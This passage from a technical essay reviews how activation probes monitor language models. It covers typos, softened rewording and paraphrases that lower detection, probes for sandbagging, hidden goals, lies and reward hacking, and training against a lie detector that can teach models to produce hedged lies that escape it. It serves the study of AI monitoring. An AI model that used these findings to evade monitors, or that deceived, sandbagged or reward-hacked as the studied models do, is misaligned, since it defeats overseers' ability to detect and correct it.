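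Anthropic makes this argument briefly in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* about the probes that guard its Claude models, saying that fooling a model's output is much easier than changing its internal representations. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) likewise says that activation monitors will probably be harder to bypass than text filters in many cases, because they depend on the model's own understanding of what it is writing.

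But the argument shows only that the meaning is somewhere in the model's activations. A probe reads one or a few directions, at one layer and certain tokens, and the meaning may be clearest elsewhere. A model could also understand exactly what a user wants without representing it as harmful, in which case even a perfect detector of represented harm would miss the request.

Typos and rewording change a model's activations far more than differences in how a computer batches prompts or rounds numbers. Those numerical differences alter every activation slightly, but in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) they reversed fewer than one in a thousand of the probes' classifications of prompts.

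### How a probe combines tokens

A prompt of n tokens produces n activations at the probe's layer, h₁ to hₙ, but the operator needs one score. The simplest probes read a single token, usually the last one in the user's message. Others average over all the tokens:

single position: score = w·hₙ

mean: score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·hⱼ

Two more elaborate designs that Kramár and colleagues tested first pass each activation through a small neural network, which turns hⱼ into yⱼ. They then use several "heads", each with its own learned vectors. In an attention probe, v scores each token and q decides how much weight the token gets. MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, has no weights and takes each head's highest token score:

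attention: score = sum over heads of [Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)]

MultiMax: score = sum over heads of maxⱼ (v·yⱼ)

In every case the probe adds a constant and applies the sigmoid, as before.

The designs differ most when only a small part of a long text is harmful. Suppose one token scores 8 and every other token scores −1. An attention probe with one head gives the high-scoring token a weight of e⁵, about 148, and each other token a weight of 1.

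| Length of text | Mean | Attention | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −0.91 | 4.4 | 8 |
| 10,000 tokens | −1.00 | −0.87 | 8 |

In the long text, even a weight of 148 is small next to the combined weight of 9,999 tokens with a weight of 1 each. MultiMax avoids this dilution, but one stray high score in a long harmless text can cause a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues also tried a compromise that averages the scores within a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

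Added words can lower a mean probe's score, as they did with the hate-speech classifiers. Harmless text added after a request can't lower a MultiMax probe's score, since each token's activation depends only on the text up to that point.

### The effect of a single typo

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how far a typo moves a model's activations. They replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in 100 ordinary prompts and compared the activations of small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google before and after. At the token with the typo, the activation rotated by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, depending on the model and layer, and its length hardly changed.

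When a vector of length R rotates by an angle θ, its tip moves a distance of 2R·sin(θ/2), so these rotations moved the activation by about 73% to 94% of its length. A linear probe's score may still change little, since only movement along w affects it.

About ten tokens after the typo, its effect had faded to less than 15% of its original size. In Llama's last layer, a typo ten tokens before the end of the message rotated the final activation by 4.7 degrees, compared with an average of 34.6 degrees between unrelated prompts. Changes at the very end had no later tokens over which to fade. Replacing the final question mark with a full stop rotated the activation by 7.9 degrees, and a more unusual substitution rotated it by 26.4. Two typos together had 1.6 to 2 times the effect of one.

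Fading makes sense because each later token starts with its own vector and attends to many earlier tokens, of which the typo is only one. Models also seem to correct typos. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) found neurons and attention heads that are especially active on misspelled input and help the model recover the intended word from its context. This correction apparently doesn't restore the original activation at the typo itself, since David and colleagues found rotations just as large in late layers as in early ones. A model can therefore understand a misspelled word while a probe reading that token receives a very different vector than it would for the correct spelling.

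### Three typing errors and a probe

To test this on a monitor, David and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using only the final token of the user's message. The data were 168,440 texts from 29 public datasets. About a third of the texts were malicious, including harmful requests, scams and attempts to hijack or trick the model. They then added an average of 3.3 ordinary typing errors, such as a mistyped letter or the wrong punctuation mark, to each test message, mostly near the end.

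| Test messages | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.998 | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| With typing errors | 0.9925 | 85.4% | 96.7% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the share of malicious messages the probe missed rose from 2.6% to 14.6%, while AUROC fell by only about half a percentage point.

Both results can be true because a malicious message can fall below the threshold and still outscore most harmless ones. Suppose a malicious message scored higher than 99.9% of harmless messages before the typos and higher than 95% after them. At a 1% FPR the monitor now misses it, but the share of harmless messages it outscores has fallen by only 0.049. If this happened to 12% of malicious messages and the other scores didn't change, the TPR would fall by 12 points and AUROC by 0.12 × 0.049, or about 0.006. AUROC actually fell by 0.0055.

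Adding errors left the median malicious message's score unchanged, but one in twenty scores fell by 0.49 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Lowering the threshold could recover the missed messages only by causing many more false alarms. Even at a 5% false positive rate, the probe caught slightly fewer of the messages with errors than it had caught of the unaltered ones at 1%.

David and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare the three models' replies to 100 prompts with and without these errors. It judged that the models had understood the same request in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were malicious, and that the replies were substantively the same in 82% to 96%. The argument's premise, that the model understands the altered request, therefore held for most prompts. The probe still performed worse, even though nobody had chosen the errors by looking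 at its scores.

Unfamiliar data lowered the probe's detection rate much more than typos did. When David and colleagues left whole datasets out of training, the probe's average TPR at 1% FPR on seven of them was 38.9% before they added typos and 35.4% afterwards. Typos lowered the average only slightly, partly because the probe already caught almost nothing on some of the seven. On the two where it did best, typos lowered the rate by 8 and 11 points, much as they did on familiar data.

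### Clustered and spread-out errors

A probe that reads many tokens should be less affected by a few errors near the end of a message. David and colleagues tested this with five probe designs and added a harsher condition with a typo in every second word. The table gives the change in TPR at 1% FPR, in percentage points.

| Probe | Tokens read | Clustered errors | Spread-out errors |
|---|---|---|---|
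| Linear | Last | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, mean | Last 16 | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Neural network, mean | All | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention | All | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax | All | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Reading more tokens almost eliminated the damage from clustered errors. A more powerful classifier didn't help if it still read only the last token. A small neural network reading only that token lost 12.5 points, about the same as the linear probe.

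When typos were spread throughout the message, averaging over all the tokens did worst, because it weights damaged and intact tokens equally. Attention and MultiMax can rely on the tokens that still carry a clear signal. The single-position probe's performance dropped less than it did with clustered errors, probably because the clustered errors always included changes near the token it read.

Putting typos in every second word is a stress test, and it also makes the model less useful. With that many typos, only 50% to 76% of replies were substantively the same as before. Across both conditions, errors switched 15 of 294 replies to malicious prompts from refusing to complying, and 12 from complying to refusing.

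### Reading after the message has ended

The effect of a typo fades within a few tokens, so a probe can avoid most of it by reading later. David and colleagues appended a fixed, neutral text of about 30 tokens to the user's message and trained the linear probe to read the activation at its end. The model then discards the added text and answers the original message, so the user sees no difference. This added less than 4 milliseconds of computation for a single request.

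They compared the suffix with the more obvious repair, training the probe on messages with random typing errors.

| Linear probe | TPR, unaltered | TPR, clustered errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 points |
| Trained on text with errors | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 points |
| Reads after a fixed suffix | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 points |

The suffix worked better even though the probe had seen no typing errors in training. A developer who trains on errors has to guess which ones users will make, but the suffix moves the probe's reading position away from any error in the message. The suffix also helped on unaltered text. Putting it in a separate system message left about half as much disturbance at the reading position as adding it to the user's message.

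On unfamiliar datasets, the suffix raised the average TPR on unaltered text from 38.9% to 47.2%, but typing errors still lowered it by 4.5 points, slightly more than without the suffix. The 0.6-point loss therefore applies only to probes tested on familiar kinds of messages.

On familiar data, the suffix shows that the evidence of malice survived the typos and that the original probe was reading it in the wrong place. Other alterations may weaken the evidence itself. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied probes that distinguish true statements from false ones. They added typos, rearranged clauses or translated the statements, then trained and tested new probes on the altered versions so that unfamiliar wording couldn't explain a poor result. On a set of simple statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B started with AUROCs of at least 0.96. The scores fell as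 the statements became more surprising to the model, as they did on three other datasets and across four model families. They fell even for questions that the model could answer correctly in their original form.

These probes read only the final token of each statement, so the difference between true and false may have survived at other tokens. But when Haller and colleagues asked Llama whether each simple statement was true, its answers got worse even faster than the probes did. Part of the loss was probably in the model's own judgement, and reading other tokens would not recover that part. Typos and rewording may also disrupt a model's judgement of truth more easily than its understanding of a request.

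### When rewording changes how harmful a request looks

Typos leave the words recognizable. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested more extensive rewording on 15 models. The test set contained 1,712 harmful requests altered with techniques such as slang, dialect, persuasive framing or an elaborate fictional wrapper, and 536 harmless requests that sounded alarming or had the same kind of wrapper.

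On new prompts resembling the training data, the activation monitors had AUROCs of at least 0.998. On the reworded set, a linear probe trained on 4,000 examples and reading the last token of the user's instruction had a median AUROC of 0.809. A classifier trained on the same examples but using sentence embeddings from a much smaller model reached 0.794, and one based on word counts reached 0.75. Access to the larger model's activations therefore helped little overall. It helped more on prompts with persuasive framing, where the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's and the probe did better in all 15 models.

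Reading the activation at a later token also helped Latent Guard, an existing method that checks whether an activation is closer to the average for harmful prompts or for harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues set its threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. It then caught 23% of the harmful prompts when it read the end of the instruction, and 44% when it read the last formatting token before the model's reply. The model refused 32% of them.

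At the later token, however, the score largely followed the model's own decision to refuse. To show this, Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models, A and B, and looked only at prompts that one of the two refused and the other answered. Let π(A) be the AUROC with which A's score predicts A's refusals on those prompts, and π(B) the same for B. They calculated

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

If the two models gave every prompt the same score, anything that helped predict A's refusals would make predictions of B's worse by the same amount, and Π would be 0. Π was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the later token. It was about twice as high, 0.45, for the model's own probability of opening its reply with a refusal. A rewording that gets a model to answer would therefore tend to lower a monitor's score at the later token too, so the monitor would be least useful on the requests the model is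 most likely to answer. It isn't clear whether a probe placed after a neutral suffix has the same problem.

The same weakness can appear at the end of the instruction when the wording makes a request seem milder. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, had a language model write 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness, from stating the aim bluntly to only implying it. Language models and human reviewers checked that the intent stayed the same. Given eight attempts at each request, Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once.

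At thresholds that gave a 1% FPR on ordinary conversations, the probes' alarms fell sharply as the wording softened.

| Probe | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 94% | 43% |
| Attention, whole prompt | 99% | 45% |

Of the 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, the linear probe missed 270 and the attention probe missed 259. Reading every token helped little here, though it had helped with clustered typos.

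Karne also measured where these requests lay along a direction in Gemma's activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The 344 requests moved towards the harmless side by an average of 3.8 standard deviations of ordinary traffic. That is a large shift, given that a threshold with a 1% FPR lay only 2.1 standard deviations above the average harmless prompt.

An indirect request is more likely to come from someone with an innocent purpose, so some fall in the score may be reasonable. But for 297 of the 344 requests, two automated graders both rated at least one of the model's answers harmful when judged as an answer to the original request, so the model had understood enough to help. Karne's results are therefore a direct counterexample to the inference that if a model represents a request, the monitor can detect that it is harmful.

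### Where two wordings lead to different behaviour

A paraphrase can also change what the model does, even when it keeps the user's meaning. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) used such cases to find where monitors are weakest.

Their monitors predict whether a model would have answered differently without a hint, rather than detecting harmful requests. In the main experiment, the user suggests an answer, and the model reads an anecdote from an online forum and says whether its author was in the wrong. The researchers also ran each prompt without the suggestion. Among the cases where the model agreed with the user, the monitor had to distinguish answers the hint had changed from those the model would have given anyway. In a second task, the monitor predicted whether an agent had accepted a code submission because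 of an instruction hidden in it.

Each monitor was a small set of extra weights switched on after the model had answered. It could use activations from the whole conversation and from many layers, so it had much wider access than a linear probe. On the forum task, its average AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98 across four models.

Monitors making the same prediction from the model's activations on a paraphrase scored only 0.87 to 0.91, even though the researchers had trained them on paraphrases. Scores were 0.95 to 0.97 when only the chat formatting or system prompt changed. Much of the difference may come from the model's own sensitivity to wording, since paraphrasing the anecdote changed the model's answer without the hint in 13% to 17% of test cases.

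Oldfield and colleagues call this paraphrase disagreement. They used it only to select cases, then tested the monitors on the original wording and behaviour. Every method did worse on the disagreement cases. A simple baseline that measured how strongly the model preferred the hinted answer fell the most, by 0.275 in AUROC. On the whole test set, this baseline did nearly as well as the trained monitors, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96. Monitors trained on the original activations still did best on the disagreement cases, often by a wider margin than on the other cases.

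The cases where two wordings lead to different behaviour are probably close calls, in which a small change in wording can change the model's answer. A developer can find them by running the model on two versions of each prompt, without anyone having to evade the monitor. An overall AUROC hides most of the problem, because both wordings lead to the same behaviour in about five cases in six.

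## Detecting behaviour that the text does not mention

An activation monitor should be most useful when the text does not reveal the behaviour. A model that gets a maths question wrong may have made a mistake, or it may be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability, for example so that a safety test underestimates it. A model may also agree with a user because the user is right or because of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. No word list or text classifier can distinguish these cases from the answer alone, but the computation that produced the answer may differ.

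Experiments on detecting unmentioned behaviour can easily introduce text that mentions it. The simplest way to make a model sandbag is to tell it to in the system prompt, the operator's instructions that come before the conversation. The model may then discuss the plan in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Attention carries information from both into later activations, so a probe may detect the instruction or the plan instead of the sandbagging.

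### Removing the revealing text

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, measured how much probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias depend on text that gives the behaviour away. The researchers filtered out such text, including system prompts and chains of thought, as is already standard practice when testing monitors that read a model's output. The probes' AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

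The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it and compared the probes' AUROC on these models with the unfiltered results.

| Behaviour | Unfiltered text | Models that never mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |

Since guessing scores 0.5, the sandbagging probe lost nearly all of its advantage over guessing, and the bias probe lost about two-thirds.

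The probes may have failed because they had learned to detect text about the behaviour, and there was none here. Alternatively, training may have taught the models to give wrong answers without representing them as wrong. In that case, even a perfect detector of hidden knowledge would have failed, because there was none to find.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examine this problem for lies, which they define as false statements that the model believes to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

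They therefore trained 13 models of their own and looked for signs of the belief outside the lie. One model secretly assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When a user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it chooses the feminine form of the verb. Other models deliberately underperform on maths questions in English, and they reasoned about doing so on 94% of questions unlike those in their training.

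Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. An established probe scored 0.85 on models that a prompt had told to lie and 0.52 on the trained models. A new probe, which reads the activation where the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so they ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but their thresholds, set on ordinary conversations, no longer separated the two well. When a system prompt rather than training gave models a gender secret, the new probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85, which fits the textual-evidence result.

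However, Cooney and colleagues kept only lies for which the chain of thought showed the hidden belief, because that is how they verified beliefs. This is partly why a language model that read the chain of thought did best, at 0.82. A test like this can't include lies that leave no trace in the chain of thought, because nobody can confirm that they are lies. A probe would be most valuable for detecting those lies.

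### Probes for reward hacking

Some of the most optimistic claims concern reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted, for example by copying an answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks for AI agents. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so it has a commercial interest in activation monitoring.

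The company's researchers used simple synthetic code examples to find a direction in activation space that accompanies reward hacking. They calculated it as a difference in means, which is the average activation on one group of examples minus the average on another. To learn what the direction represents, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One passage describes manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another describes an image-processing program that cheated by hiding information in its output.

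These passages have little in common with code, which suggests that the direction represents something like cheating in general. But both passages are about cheating, so they don't show that a probe would detect a hack that the model never discusses. A direction that responds to any discussion of cheating would respond when a model writes about cheating in its chain of thought, and Goodfire says that reward-hacking models often reason about hidden tests or note that they are in an evaluation.

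Goodfire also reports that its probes catch hacks that language models reading the chain of thought miss, which would be useful in practice. But a monitor can miss a hack even when the text contains evidence of it. In *A False Average* (2026), a text monitor that saw only the model's actions flagged none of one set of hacks at its threshold. Its scores still ranked those hacks above legitimate solutions with an AUROC of 0.73, although length alone reached 0.67 because the hacks were shorter. A probe could catch hacks that this monitor missed by using the same evidence with a better threshold.

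Detecting obvious hacks may not require a probe. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small Qwen model trained on arithmetic with a deliberate bug in the program that graded its answers. Probes detected the hacks almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output, such as string matching. The model learned only obvious hacks, so the experiment doesn't show how well probes would detect subtle ones.

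### What a matched-text test needs

Like Schwarz's matched pairs, the harmless and malicious prompts in *The Illusion of Intent* share vocabulary but contain different requests. A more decisive test would keep the text the same and vary the behaviour.

Text can't be completely identical if the model is also identical. An activation is a function of the model's weights θ and the text t up to that point:

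h = f(θ, t)

If the same model processes the same tokens twice, it computes the same activations, apart from rounding, and a probe gives the same score. Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that someone who knew the weights could therefore calculate every activation from the text, so an observer can learn more from the activations than from the text only if they don't know the weights. The extra information is about the weights, for example a habit the model learned in training.

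To test whether a probe detects behaviour that the text does not mention, a researcher can give the same text to two models with different training, or give one model two texts that differ in a detail that doesn't reveal the answer. The label has to come from outside the text, for example from how each model was trained or from a second run under different conditions. There should also be independent evidence that the model represents the behaviour, because otherwise a failed probe would be hard to interpret. The researcher should train the probe on other data so that it can't just learn to recognise which model the activations came from.

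### The same denial from different models

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this test. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model should have known was false. Most of the training data consists of existing conversations extended with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. The conversation itself usually shows whether the reply is true. The most elaborate probe, called axial, is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and from all the tokens of the last exchange.

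They then tested the probe on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues. When two versions deny having the same goal, only the one that has it is lying. The researchers removed the chain of thought, so nothing in the conversation showed which version was lying. In one comparison, the probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

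That pair was an unusually easy case. The next table compares each version's denials of its own goal with its honest denials of other goals. Self-report is a simpler method that needs no probe. It involves asking the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probability that it admits lying with the probability that it repeats the denial, regardless of which answer it would actually write.

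| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies the probe caught at 2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
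| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Sandbags on maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

For most versions, the activations evidently contain information about the lie that the visible conversation doesn't. However, for seven of the eight versions, the probe caught at most about half of the lies at a strict threshold. Self-report had about the same median AUROC, 0.91, so a developer can often get this information from the model's output probabilities without training a probe. As in the earlier study, the researchers kept only lies for which the chain of thought showed the hidden goal, so these results may also overstate how well the methods detect lies that the model doesn't reason about.

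The Bird Labs version provides a further check because it pursues its goal only when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. When the prompt says "free" instead, the model behaves normally, so its denial is a lie only in the enterprise case. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free customers. The word "enterprise" doesn't suggest dishonesty, so a filter for suspicious language would have had no basis for separating the two groups.

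Sandbagging was again the hardest behaviour to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the maths version doesn't represent itself as a sandbagger when it is only answering questions about its goals. To test this, they first had it answer a maths question, so that it sandbagged just before the denial. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. But this also put a wrong answer into the conversation, whereas the honest denials followed questions on other topics. The probe's training data contained many false answers followed by claims of honesty, so the probe may have detected the wrong answer rather than the hidden goal. The result supports their explanation, but the wrong answer is the kind of textual evidence that a matched-text test is meant to remove.

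The same probes also did well at monitoring AI agents that had a secret side task, such as leaking passwords, alongside their ordinary work. Once an agent had begun its side task, the best probe flagged more of its steps than language models reading its actions did, at a 1% false positive rate. On the largest Qwen model, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than Kimi K3 did as a text monitor.

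This is strong evidence that probes can be useful in practice, but the agents' side tasks were written in their system prompts. The text monitors didn't receive those prompts, while attention could carry their content into the probes' input activations. Those prompts alone can't explain the result, because the harmless comparison steps included earlier steps from the same runs. Still, a step towards a side task is easier to recognise if you know what the task is.

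### Turning activations into text

We can't tell what a model was computing from the number a probe returns. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a written explanation instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training two copies of a language model together. One copy turns an activation h into a short text, and the other tries to produce a reconstruction ĥ from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for a small reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖², the same measure that SAEs use.

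Explanations from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) sometimes mention things the model doesn't write. Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in a test of destructive actions, 16% of cases showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. In a separate exercise, auditors found the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

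Nobody can check directly whether Claude suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that making test prompts more realistic reduced the apparent suspicion, as one would expect if the suspicion were real. But more realistic prompts may also look less like benchmark questions. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that linear probes for detecting such suspicion mostly responded to the structured format of benchmark prompts. That study didn't test NLAs, but they could also be responding to format.

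NLAs also invent details, and accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee accurate explanations. Denamganaï proves the second point with a simple idea. If the first copy always swapped the words "copyright" and "trademark", and the second copy learned to undo the swap, the reconstruction would be just as good, but the explanation would mislead a human reader.

To measure how much a monitor can learn from the explanations, Denamganaï had a language model write short, true accounts of conversations, along with false versions that changed one or two claims. Each monitor then had to rank the true account above the false ones. Some accounts are easy to pick out without evidence, so Denamganaï also gave each monitor evidence from the wrong conversation and used the resulting AUROC as a floor:

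gain = (AUROC − floor) / (1 − floor)

For example, a language model reading the explanations of Qwen2.5-7B's activations scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 12%. The table shows the results for 96 conversations with that model, first with the true account as written and then with a paraphrase of it.

| Evidence | Monitor | Gain, original wording | Gain, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
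| Transcript | Language model | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| NLA explanation | Language model | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Activation | The NLA's reconstruction model | 17.7% | 2.4% |
| Activation | Linear probe for general content | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The paraphrase changed only the account the monitors were evaluating and left the conversation the same, so this isn't a test of evasion. After the paraphrase, the gains of the two activation-based methods were statistically indistinguishable from zero, which shows that they had mostly matched the wording of the true account. The language model reading the explanations kept its small gain, and did better on Gemma-3-12B, at about 25%. All these methods could usually identify which conversation an activation came from, so they captured its general subject but few of the details.

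Reading the transcript was bound to work better here, because the transcript settles which account is true. Denamganaï therefore ran another experiment to test whether a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer, which the transcript leaves open. Oldfield and colleagues also studied this question. For example, Qwen answers a multiple-choice question with B, but switches to D when told that a professor favours D. In a matching control, the professor favours B and Qwen answers B, as it would have without the hint. Both transcripts contain a hint followed by the suggested letter, so only a run without the hint shows whether it changed the answer.

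A linear probe trained on the activation just before the answer separated the two cases with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions. Part of that could come from knowing the correct answers, because the hints that changed an answer pointed to wrong options, while most control hints pointed to right ones. Guessing only from whether the hint was right would score 0.82 on the first set. On questions that the model got wrong even without a hint, where knowing the correct answer could not help, the probe still reached 0.84, though with a wide margin of error (0.67 to 0.96). Denamganaï chose the text position where the probe worked best on Qwen, which may inflate its results, but at the corresponding position in Gemma the probe scored higher, at 0.87 and 0.76.

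None of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. No monitor that read these explanations gained more than 8%. On cases where every hint pointed to a wrong answer, a language model reading the transcript gained 17% for Qwen, perhaps by judging how tempting the hint was, but only 4% for Gemma. The simple probe, trained for this one question, detected information that the explanations left out.

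## Training a model with a monitor in the loop

Most experiments so far have not used the monitor to train the model. But a developer with a working lie detector has good reason to use it in training too, because careful human reviewers are expensive and a probe can check every answer cheaply. If training penalizes the answers that the detector flags, the model may become more honest, or it may only get flagged less often.

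### How training lowers alarms

In reinforcement learning, a model (called the policy) writes many answers, a reward function scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. When a monitor's alarms reduce the reward, training favours anything that sets off fewer of them. The model may behave better, or it may only change its wording or its internal representation.

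A toy example shows how an apparent improvement in behaviour can turn into a change of wording. Suppose a model can answer an awkward question honestly, with a blunt lie or with a hedged lie. An honest answer earns a reward of 1. A lie earns 2 if the detector misses it and −1 if it is caught. The detector catches 90% of blunt lies, so they earn −0.7 on average, but only 10% of hedged lies, which earn 1.7 on average. Each round of training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(average reward), then rescales the probabilities to total 100%.

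| Rounds of training | Honest | Blunt lie | Hedged lie | All lies | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 40% | 35% |
| 2 | 92% | 2% | 6% | 8% | 2% |
| 5 | 64% | 0% | 36% | 36% | 4% |
| 10 | 5% | 0% | 95% | 95% | 9% |

After two rounds the model is more honest. After ten it lies almost all the time, but it sets off only about a quarter as many alarms as it did at the start. A developer who looked only at the alarms would conclude in both cases that the model had improved greatly.

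The hedged lie becomes more common during training because it scores best, whether or not the model intends to fool the detector. If the model had never produced one, training would have made it honest. The result therefore depends on both the reward and which answers the model tries during training.

Whether a change in representation can also lower the alarms depends on whose activations the detector reads. If θ stands for the policy's weights and t for the text, a linear detector attached to the policy computes its score from

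w·f(θ, t)

Training can change both the weights θ and the text t. If the detector reads the activations of a frozen copy made before training, with weights θ₀, the score is computed from w·f(θ₀, t), and the policy's new weights can affect it only by changing what the policy writes. Models often escaped probes, though not always completely, when researchers deliberately trained them to (*Neural Chameleons*) or instructed them to (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*).

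### A lie detector that helps to label answers

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied a frozen detector in a more ordinary setting, where nobody was trying to teach the model to evade it. Developers often train language models on human preferences between pairs of answers. This training can reward deception, because a rater who doesn't notice a lie may prefer it to an unwelcome truth. More careful reviewers would catch the lie, but they cost more.

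The study's scheme uses a detector to decide which answers are worth the cost of careful review. Careful reviewers label a small sample of answers, and the developer trains the detector on that sample. The detector then checks the remaining answers. Those it flags go to the careful reviewers, and ordinary raters judge the rest.

To simulate this, Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter. The company's chief financial officer asks the app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant describes the fault in the truthful answer and says everything has been working normally in the deceptive one. Cundy and Gleave counted an answer as deceptive only if the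 background information directly contradicted it.

The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of the answer. The researchers trained it on 5% of the examples. On the rest, it had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.903 for a detector that used SAE features whose labels mentioned deception. The researchers could adjust the probe's sensitivity by moving the threshold. It caught about 68% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1% and about 91% at 1%, but catching more than 99% required a false positive rate above 10%.

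Simulated raters then chose between the two answers in each pair. Their choices followed the rewards in the toy example, which come from this study: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. The chance of choosing the truthful answer was

P(truth preferred) = e^(R_truth) / (e^(R_truth) + e^(R_lie))

An undetected lie therefore beat the truth about 73% of the time. The detector affected training only through the labels.

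### The same labels under two training methods

Cundy and Gleave used the labels to train Llama with two algorithms. One, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. It uses only the answers already in the dataset, so Llama gets no feedback on answers it generates itself.

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes eight answers to each question, and training makes the ones that score better than the rest of the group more likely. The scores come from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict the raters' preferences. Since those preferences partly reflect the detector's alarms, the reward model also learns something about which lies the detector misses.

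Both methods began with a reference model, a version of Llama that had briefly trained on the preferred answers. GRPO also includes a penalty for drifting away from that model. It maximizes

J = R − β·KL

R is the reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β, which was 0.1 by default in the study, sets the strength of the penalty.

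GPT-4o judged whether the trained policies' new answers were deceptive, and agreed with human labels 91% of the time. The table gives results for three of these policies on 100 questions.

| Training method | Detector's TPR in labelling | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original Llama lied in 22% of its answers, typically when, in the background, outsiders had taken control of the assistant or when the lie was fairly harmless. GRPO produced mostly honest policies when the detector was sensitive, but once the TPR fell below about 70% to 75%, the share of lies rose sharply to more than 85%, about four times the original rate. With DPO, the share rose gradually as the TPR fell and stayed below 25% at realistic TPRs, so at worst it was close to the original rate.

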